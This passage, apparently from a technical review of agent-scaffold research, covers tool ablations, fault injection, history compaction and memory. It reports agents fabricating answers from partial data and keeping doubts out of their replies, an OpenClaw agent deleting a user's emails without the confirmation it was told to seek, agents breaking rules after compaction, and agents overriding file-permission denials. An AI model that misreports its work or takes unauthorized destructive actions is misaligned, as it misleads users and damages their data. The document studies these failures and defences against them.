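Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a similar scaffold for programming. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one attempt per task. The table shows how removing a component changed the odds of failure. Values above 1 mean the component helped, and asterisks mark significant differences.

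| Model | Command line only: SWE-bench | Command line only: Terminal-Bench | No planning: SWE-bench | No planning: Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 2.97* | 4.47* | 2.14* | 1.58 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 1.07 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 0.85* | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.63* | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The smallest model depended on both the file tools and planning. With only a command line, it kept calling file tools that had been removed, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended after such calls. Without planning, its median SWE-bench run lasted 5 turns instead of 40, and 69% of runs ended before it had edited anything.

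Nemotron-3 550B did better with the command line alone and cost 53% less on SWE-bench, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. Planning made little difference to its success rate but cut its cost by about 30%, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

Model size does not fully explain the pattern. Mistral Medium 3.5 solved 68.6% of SWE-bench tasks with all the tools and 45.4% with only the command line, but on Terminal-Bench it did slightly better with only the command line. When it had all the tools, it used the command line for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on SWE-bench.

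The comparison of eight tools with one doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools, because moving to the command line also changed the instructions and removed two safeguards: an automatic check after edits and a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues added four file tools to a command-line scaffold, which raised ProgramBench scores by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this changed the kinds of tools as well as their number. Guo and colleagues found that clear descriptions help most when an agent has up to 150 extra tools, which suggests that a long list does harm partly by making tools harder to tell apart.

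Fan and colleagues also varied the context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, Mistral solved 12.6% of SWE-bench tasks without context management and 63.8% with their most complete version of it (odds ratio 12). With 128,000 tokens, it solved 67.4% and 68.6% (odds ratio 1.1). Context management helped largely by preventing runs from overflowing the window, and the choice of compaction method affected the success rate much less.

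### Adding several components at once

Components that help on their own may interfere with each other. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt, and each run lasted at most four steps.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions. Liu repeated ten of the larger combinations in this way, and all ten scored below tool use alone, six of them significantly. On school math problems, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, with 43% correct, compared with 22% for tool use alone and 24% for all five components.

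Liu then fitted a main-effects model to the 32 HotpotQA scores:

score = constant + the sum of a fixed effect for each component present

The model explained 91.6% of the variance, but tool use alone accounts for 86%, according to a calculation from the published scores. The average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them, partly because the tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining variance, and the rest is interaction and noise. The model's good fit therefore doesn't show that an analyst could rate each component separately. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present.

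Some effects also changed direction with model size. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. The 70B result comes from a single run on 100 questions and is only suggestive. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 in the combinations tested, so the extra components had no noticeable effect on its score.

When Hu and colleagues added their full set of components to mini-SWE-agent, its ProgramBench scores rose by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than with any single component. Their components were working software rather than prompt text, their models were much stronger, and their runs often exceeded 100 steps. However, they tested the components only one at a time or all together. Two of them, context compression and general-purpose helper agents, lowered both models' scores when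 added alone, so a scaffold without those two might have done better.

### Ordering scaffolds from poor to good

SPAR-H can rank interfaces because an ambiguous label makes errors more likely for almost any trained operator. Agent features such as "more tools" or "has planning" cannot be ranked this way. In Fan and colleagues' results, removing the specialized tools multiplied the odds of failure by between 0.76 and 4.5, depending on the model, so an average would describe none of the four models well.

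The effect of context management is more consistent in direction, since switching it off never clearly helped in MH-Lab or in the coding experiments. Yet context compression lowered the scores of Hu and colleagues' two models by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Without it, their prompts averaged about 38,000 and 71,000 tokens, far below the 350,000-token budget. The compression module shortened large tool outputs even when there was plenty of room, which probably removed details the agents still needed. A rating would be more useful if it covered whether runs are likely to outgrow the context window and what the scaffold does if they do.

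SPAR-H's worst interface level, a control that works against its users' expectations, is a better analogy than a count of features. A scaffold that requires `tool_call` is similar, because both models in MH-Lab tended to call a tool by its name. But control-room operators largely share the same expectations, while models differ even within a family. The command-line interface that suited Nemotron-3 550B misled the 30B model.

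An analyst could look for such mismatches by counting rejected calls in a short trial, but would still have to measure the failures separately. In the risk-score tasks, Qwen averaged 18 rejected calls per run and lost none of its score, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 12 and lost more than a quarter.

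## Experiments that make tools fail

The experiments above changed how tools appear to an agent, but the tools worked. In everyday use, services time out, passwords expire and searches return only part of the data. Researchers study these problems with fault injection, a method borrowed from software testing. They place a layer between the agent and its tools that passes most calls through unchanged. At a chosen step, the layer returns a timeout, denies access, rejects a parameter as if someone had renamed it, cuts off part of a result or alters a value. The model, the task and the rest of the scaffold stay the same, so a different outcome must come from the fault or from chance.

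A fault is loud if the tool returns an explicit error, and silent if it returns a plausible result that is wrong or incomplete. Researchers also control how long a fault lasts. A retry can overcome a temporary fault, but if the fault is permanent, the agent has to find another way to do the task or report that it cannot finish.

### A false total from half a table

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and a way around the injected fault. In one task, an agent had to total the revenue in a table. The read ran normally, but the injection layer removed half the rows and returned the rest without an error. The agent added up the rows it received and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

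Kaynar and colleagues count the answer as a fabrication even though the agent's arithmetic was right, because the agent gave a total for all the rows without having seen them all. Their category therefore includes real calculations from bad data as well as invented numbers. Both mislead the user, but a check that catches invented numbers may miss a correct sum of the wrong rows.

They tested four agents with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

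| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Some of these failures, especially Llama-3.1-8B's, would probably have happened without a fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault also made a large difference, as these six of the nine types show.

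| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| File permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents almost never recovered from a denied permission, but they usually reported the failure. If a reported failure costs $10 and a fabrication $500, as in the earlier insurance example, a hundred runs with denied permissions cost about $8,400. A hundred runs with partial results cost about $19,400, even though fewer of them failed.

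The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial results is probably too low, because in about 100 of the 324 runs the fault never fired or had nothing to remove. If all the fabrications came from the other runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but this conclusion depends heavily on one fault type, partial results. The other eight faults had fabrication rates between 6% and 16%, a narrower range than the four models had.

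### Accepting bad data without a check

Because different faults affected different tools, Kaynar and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the returned content. The same call, at the same point in the same 27 tasks, returned a partial result, an empty result or a denial.

| Returned content | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
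| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The odds of fabrication were 2.8 times as high with a partial result as with a denial, while the rate of honest failure hardly changed. After a denial, agents mostly found the right answer another way. They had little reason to try this when the data looked complete. The effect was large for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 25% of runs with partial results and none with denials, and small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

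Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives them and bases its answer on them. When the data were partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Across all permanent faults, agents fabricated in 7% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, and in 21% of runs where they retried at most once. This difference doesn't show that persistence prevents fabrication, because a partial result never visibly fails, so every run with one falls into the group that retried at most once.

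### How often agents notice

Three other experiments confirm that silent faults are harder for agents to handle. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts and other environments. Another model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with loud faults and 58.8% with silent ones. The odds of missing a fault were about seven times as high when it was silent. Detection rates for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters were within a percentage point of one another, although each requires a different response.

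Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so some apparent detections of silent faults may reflect a general tendency to report problems.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a normal run, replays it with one tool response changed, and can then test a fix against the same fault. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, and the agents passed between 77 and 105. The agents handled 92% of the scenarios with errors such as timeouts and denied access, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented this figure as current, although the result included the year.

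*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop in task completion, on ToolMaze, a benchmark the team built from chains of simulated tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when there were no faults, 60% with a temporary loud fault and 7% with a temporary silent one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77%, 49% and 6%, respectively.

Kraishan found almost no such effect on recovery, defined as reaching the same final state as a run without faults. Two runs without faults reached the same final state 63.3% of the time. The rate was slightly lower with altered values (60.4%), timeouts (59.6%) and renamed parameters (59.2%). Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%.

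The two results probably differ because of what each benchmark scores. In ToolMaze, most tool results feed into later steps, so a wrong value spreads. Kraishan judged recovery by comparing the final state of the environment, such as its files and bookings. An agent that read a wrong account balance and repeated it to the user would not have changed that state, so it would have counted as recovered.

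### Larger models and different scaffolds

A larger model may complete more tasks without being much better at handling faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the same open model in three scaffolds, with and without faults, over 1,350 runs. They used their tool, MCP-Injector, to inject faults in proportion to the problems reported for public MCP servers. Faults cut the average score for completing a task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The test was severe because 91% of the reported problems were permanent.

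The 120-billion-parameter model retained no larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model. But the confidence interval runs from 39 percentage points less to 37 points more, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from size. Zhu and colleagues compared six open models and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with scores 17.9 points higher for success without faults and 4.9 points higher for recovery from faults, though the models also differed in ways other than size.

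The MCP-Injector experiment left the scaffold's effect uncertain. LangChain's performance fell the least, but the statistical evidence was weak, and one of the other two scaffolds made many more tool calls and so encountered more faults. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found that agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults in a simple ReAct loop and from 35 of 52 when the scaffold also had the model reflect on its failures. That difference could be due to chance. In AgentCheck, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 of 120 scenarios in each of the two scaffolds it ran in.

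In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered tool results in data analysis tasks without changing the underlying data tables, so an agent could still find the right answer by checking. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly despite the alterations.

| Model | Scaffold | Altered numbers or rankings | Altered labels or meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | LangGraph | 32% | 79% |
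| GPT-5.4-mini | smolagents | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AutoGen | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LangGraph | 68% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | smolagents | 85% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AutoGen | 82% | 88% |

With both models, LangGraph was the worst scaffold when numbers were wrong and the best when labels were wrong, while smolagents was the reverse. For GPT-5.4-mini, the odds of failure were 3.5 times as high in LangGraph as in smolagents with numerical faults, and 4.4 times as high in smolagents as in LangGraph with label faults. These results come from only 34 and 24 tasks, but they suggest that a scaffold's tolerance for silent faults depends on the type of fault.

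The source of a wrong result can also affect whether a model repeats it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave models wrong results for arithmetic problems. Six models repeated the wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came from a code tool, and in 1.8% when the user supplied it. The models had different tools available in the two conditions, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. For web search results, the source made little difference.

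Yang, Song and colleagues found that some of the more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted false search results about half the time. They did so in 33% to 40% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without a tool. None of these benchmarks tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may notice more faults, but improvement on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that they do.

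### Whether reasoning helps

The evidence on reasoning appears to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% for partial results. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so fabrications replaced honest failures. Kraishan compared reasoning and ordinary versions from three model families. The reasoning versions detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often.

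The two experiments changed different things. When Kaynar and colleagues' agents didn't write out their reasoning, they went straight to the next action, whereas Kraishan's prompt told even the ordinary models to work step by step. In two of Kraishan's three pairs, the models also differed in their training. The third pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, where the gap was 6.2 points and significant in only some analyses. Kraishan also counts a fault as missed if the agent notices it but doesn't say so.

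Such silence is common. In the arithmetic test by Yang, Song and colleagues, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the runs where they reported the wrong number. In most of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct number. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated false results included a warning to the user. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes the reverse, in which agents received a wrong calculator result and used a different, often correct, value without mentioning the error.

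Reasoning probably reduces reliance on bad data. With reasoning, the larger Qwen model's rate of adopting wrong calculations fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. But the agent may not mention its doubts in its answer, so an operator would need to inspect the reasoning too.

### Warnings, retries and clearer results

The simplest remedy is to warn the agent that its tools may fail. Results have varied:

- **A request to check every result:** Kraishan added this to the prompts of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. They noticed 59.6% of silent faults with it and 60.6% without it.
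- **An instruction never to invent values:** Kaynar and colleagues found that this cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%.
- **A warning with instructions for handling faults:** In ToolMaze, this raised success with temporary silent faults from 7% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at 9%.

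The ToolMaze prompt was more specific than the other two. It listed what to check, such as missing fields and implausible values, and told the agent to stop and report any step it could not complete. ToolMaze's faults were also easier to recognize, since they included physically impossible values and irrelevant answers, whereas a table with half its rows missing may contain nothing suspicious. Kraishan also cites a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a short disclaimer helped models detect silent errors. Those models judged a single result on request, which is easier than noticing an error in the middle of a long task.

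Automatic retries work well when a fault is temporary and produces an error. For Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest agent in AgentCheck, retries raised the number of timeouts handled correctly from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. The number of stale-data cases handled correctly stayed at 3 or 4 of 10, because no error triggered a retry. Tao and Yin found that retrying the whole task helped when only one result had been altered. When later results were altered too, agents adopted wrong answers even after checking. A check is therefore much more useful if it draws on a separate source.

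Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combines a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the values in an answer appear in the tool results and recalculates totals. If something doesn't match, the agent has one chance to revise. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When tools returned partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor steps in after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results. Recalculating the false revenue total wouldn't have exposed it either, because it matched the rows that the agent had received.

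Changing the tool's output can prevent this problem. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but whose output left out limits on their searches or results. Adding the missing details substantially reduced unsupported claims for three of four types of failure. In one test, the models checking the answers went from accepting all 90 wrong answers to rejecting all 90. The evidence comes from a single system, and the method works only for limits that the tool can report. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, similarly recommends including known limitations in the agent's final output.

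Giving an agent more freedom to repair its environment can also help. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate with denied files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. But in a real deployment, the denial might be a deliberate safeguard.

### Missing and misleading information

SPAR-H treats a missing interface and a misleading one as the same level, with a multiplier of 50. For agents, they should probably be separate, because a missing tool more often leaves work unfinished and a misleading result more often leads to false answers. In Kraishan's experiment, a missing tool prevented recovery much more often than an altered value did. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, partial data led to fabrication much more often than a denial did. Which failure ranks as worse therefore depends on whether the analyst cares about unfinished work or false answers.

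It is more useful to group failures by whether the tool signals the problem. An empty list of a patient's allergies could mean the patient has none or the search failed. Agents in AgentCheck handled unexplained empty results correctly only 42% of the time, slightly less often than they handled stale data correctly. Kaynar and colleagues found that empty results caused only slightly more fabrication than denials did, so the risk probably depends on whether "nothing found" is a believable answer to the task.

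None of these experiments measures how often tools fail in normal use, a figure also needed to model risk. Suppose one call in a thousand returns a partial result without an error. An agent that makes 20 calls per task will then receive at least one such result in about 2% of tasks. If it fabricates in 38% of those, about 0.8% of all tasks will end in a false answer. That would nearly double the failure rate of an agent that already fails on 1% of its tasks, but would matter little for one that fails on 10%.

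Public bug reports give only a rough idea of which faults occur. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sorts 407 reports into five categories, and the developers surveyed confirmed that all the MCP-specific categories occur in practice. In the reports MCP-Injector is based on, 71% of the faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing responses. Silent faults are probably more common than in these reports, because people can report only the problems they notice. An operator could get a better estimate by comparing a sample of logged tool results with the original data.

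## Experiments on history compaction and external memory

A scaffold that shortens an agent's history can mislead the agent, as can a tool that returns half a table without an error message. If a summary of the history omits a figure or an instruction, the model usually has no sign that anything is missing.

The history of a long task can outgrow the context window. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model processes the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps ends with a history of 200,000 tokens, but the model processes about 10 million in total. Longer contexts also reduced accuracy by 14% to 85% in studies cited in *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), even though all the relevant information was still there.

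### What each method keeps and loses

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has this history:

1. The user asks it to pay the supplier invoices in a folder, and to ask before any payment over $5,000.
2. The agent lists the invoices. The output shows Hall, $1,200; Orr, $7,400; and Reyes, $900.
3. The agent opens the May ledger, finds that Reyes has already been paid, and decides to skip that invoice.
4. The agent pays Hall and receives a receipt.
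5. The agent looks up Orr's account number.

The scaffold now has to shorten the history but keeps steps 4 and 5 in full.

| Method | What replaces steps 1 to 3 | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Nothing | The request, the $5,000 rule, the invoice list and the reason for skipping Reyes |
| Observation masking | The request, the agent's reasoning and actions, and placeholders for the tool outputs | The invoice amounts, until it lists them again |
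| Compaction | "Reyes already paid. Next step: pay Orr $7,400." | The $5,000 rule |
| External memory | Any notes the agent saved earlier and now retrieves | Anything it did not save or does not look up |

Many scaffolds never truncate the first request, which would preserve the rule here. Masking only slows the growth of the history, while repeated compaction can keep it below a fixed size. But compaction also adds new text. Here, the summary lists the payment to Orr as the next step, although the user never approved it.

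### Masking compared with summaries

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Masking hid every tool output older than the last ten turns. After 31 turns, the summary method summarized the oldest 21 and kept the last ten in full. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
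|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking tool outputs and summarizing history both cut costs by roughly half in four of the five configurations, and summaries had no consistent advantage over masking. Masking works well in SWE-agent because tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, both methods significantly reduced success, and summaries multiplied the odds of failure by 1.5. This is an exception to Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that neither method significantly reduces success.

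The best masking window depended on the scaffold. A window of ten turns worked well in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, which keeps failed edits in the history. In a test on 50 tasks, masking with a 58-turn window performed as well as summaries in OpenHands too.

Later work with newer models supports the earlier finding on success but not the one on cost. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), masking reduced the number of GLM runs that hit the context limit from 21 to between 4 and 6, and raised the share of tasks solved by 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points. However, model providers now often charge much less for text that matches the start of the previous prompt. Masking one more output at every turn changes that text and forfeits the discount. With the discounted text at a tenth of the normal price, the published figures imply that masking at every turn cost nearly 40% more than keeping the full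 history. Masking only when the expected savings covered the lost discount cost 13% less than keeping the full history.

### Blocked and repeated actions

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied compaction on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. The apps keep their data, so an agent can look up anything lost from its history. The table gives the share of tasks solved with a context budget of 4,096 tokens. The standard summary prompt comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The researchers optimized the other prompt by testing how agents behaved just after a compaction.

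| Model | Tasks | Full history | Truncation | Summary, standard prompt | Summary, optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | Easy | 95.6% | 92.1% | 87.7% | 94.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Hard | 75.4% | 33.3% | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Easy | 93.9% | 93.0% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Hard | 77.8% | 27.8% | 25.4% | 72.2% |

Across all tasks, Kimi's odds of failure were 6.4 times as high with the standard prompt as with the optimized one, while MiniMax's were only 1.3 times as high. The wording of a single prompt, which users rarely see, therefore mattered more for Kimi than most of the whole-scaffold swaps described earlier. These effects are probably larger than they would be for most deployed agents, which have far larger budgets.

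Compaction also made results less repeatable. Over two runs with its full history, MiniMax solved 77% of tasks both times and 94% at least once. With standard summaries, it solved 60% both times and 83% at least once.

To find the cause, Min, Wu and colleagues restored the same app state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue from either the summary or the history it replaced. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or returned an error about 11 percentage points more often than with the full history. From the second action on, agents with the summary repeated more of their earlier calls. In a separate test at the point where a run had ended, agents with a 2,000-token summary stopped in 45% of samples, compared with 67% for agents with the full history, apparently because they had trouble recognizing that the work was done.

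### Plans that agents treat as facts

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 had instructions to include decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. They then checked 26,881 entries in OpenClaw summaries against earlier tool outputs and summaries. At most 3% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no source there, compared with up to 68% of to-do items.

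In one AppWorld task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The agent failed the task in two of three runs.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific summary entry, and 25 of those entries either had no support in the tool outputs or contradicted them. In a separate check, however, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported entries. Agents presumably also follow summary entries in successful runs.

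The results of removing the unsupported entries are better evidence that they cause harm. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, removing them raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 64.3% to 73.2%. The gain was smaller in the other three combinations of model and benchmark, and in one of them average success fell by a percentage point.

Chen, Pan and colleagues found a different pattern in coding and web research, where omissions caused about 90% of compaction failures. The two results are compatible because Min and Chen looked for entries that the agent had carried out, which excludes omissions. AppWorld agents could also look up lost data and always kept the original request.

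The Slipstream method checks a summary of the agent's history against what the agent does next. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues working from the full history, usually for two to four steps. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that those steps relied on, and the scaffold repairs the summary if necessary. The success rate rose in all 12 configurations, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. When the researchers let the agent continue but skipped the check, the success rate barely changed, so the improvement came from the check.

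The model that writes the summary also makes a difference. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the summarizer. The agent solved 55.5% of coding tasks with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with those from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The odds ratio between best and worst is 1.3, even though there was only about one compaction per run. But the evaluation used 200 tasks, so two runs of the same setup could differ by about 5 points by chance.

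### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails even though it had been told to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists an attempt to delete emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that includes a command to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep.

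In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that the inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost the original instruction. She had also tried to delete all the instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

A controlled experiment shows that the explanation is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait was missing from 75 of the summaries, including those in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions,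 perhaps because some summaries had changed the task to deleting emails.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect across seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing outside the company. Agents broke their rule in 0% of runs with the full history and 30% after compaction. Three judge models examined 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it survived compaction and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't. Agents that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time, only slightly more often than those that had lost it.

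The odds ratio for Chen's main result is undefined because none of the 189 runs with the full history had a violation. If those runs were independent, the true rate was probably below 1.6%, and the odds ratio would be more than 25, larger than that of any scaffold change described so far. However, the compaction was deliberately aggressive. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15.

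The risk also depended on the type of rule and where it was stored. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a social security number. Rules in the system message, which the scaffold did not compact, lost none of their effect.

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows how often agents broke a company policy, with 15 runs per cell.

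| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, determines the risk. The summarizer clearly matters, but the range from 33% to 93% in the first row suggests that the agent does too.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether compaction preserved 15 user constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens or more. On average, only 17% survived. Some of these histories joined more than a hundred separate chats, which may have made early constraints look irrelevant. But in real coding histories, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

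Asking for constraints in the compaction prompt may not be enough to preserve them. The Codex prompt, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), already asks for "constraints, or user preferences". When Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically to preserve constraints, fewer than 40% survived in the chat histories. More than 90% survived when a small model copied any constraints from each user message into a separate list, which the scaffold then attached to the summary.

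Summaries can also contain invented rules. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found that 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries from two small models contained restrictions with no basis, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained false permissions. In the main test, replacing the invented restrictions with neutral text did not significantly change how often agents asked for confirmation. Replacing false permissions reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but Chu chose that analysis after seeing the data. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

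### Notes that outlast the session

External memory stores information in files or a database for the agent to retrieve. It can preserve details that a summary would drop, but the agent has to find and use them. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes contained the correct, most recent value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

Notes can also go out of date. If Orr changes banks, an agent that relies on a saved account number will send the next payment to the wrong place. *When Does Memory Help?* tested the effect of adding stale records and found statistically significant harm in only one of the memory systems. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects, but the experiment was a pilot and could easily have missed moderate ones.

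The risk is probably greater when a model keeps rewriting its notes into general lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), one agent got worse at the problems it had built its memory from. The model grouped unrelated cases together and drew overly broad lessons, and each rewrite built on the errors of the last. Preventing it from rewriting old entries recovered 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons while it wrote new ones recovered 26.8.

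An error in memory can outlive the session that produced it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that reuses a stored error from one that acts on the error and then writes it into a new lesson. In the second case, deleting the original note no longer removes the error. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors over several turns of conversation and found that they spread mainly through memory updates. Correcting the memory worked better than correcting the conversation alone, and correcting both removed nearly all of the remaining effect.

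### Why the effect depends on task length

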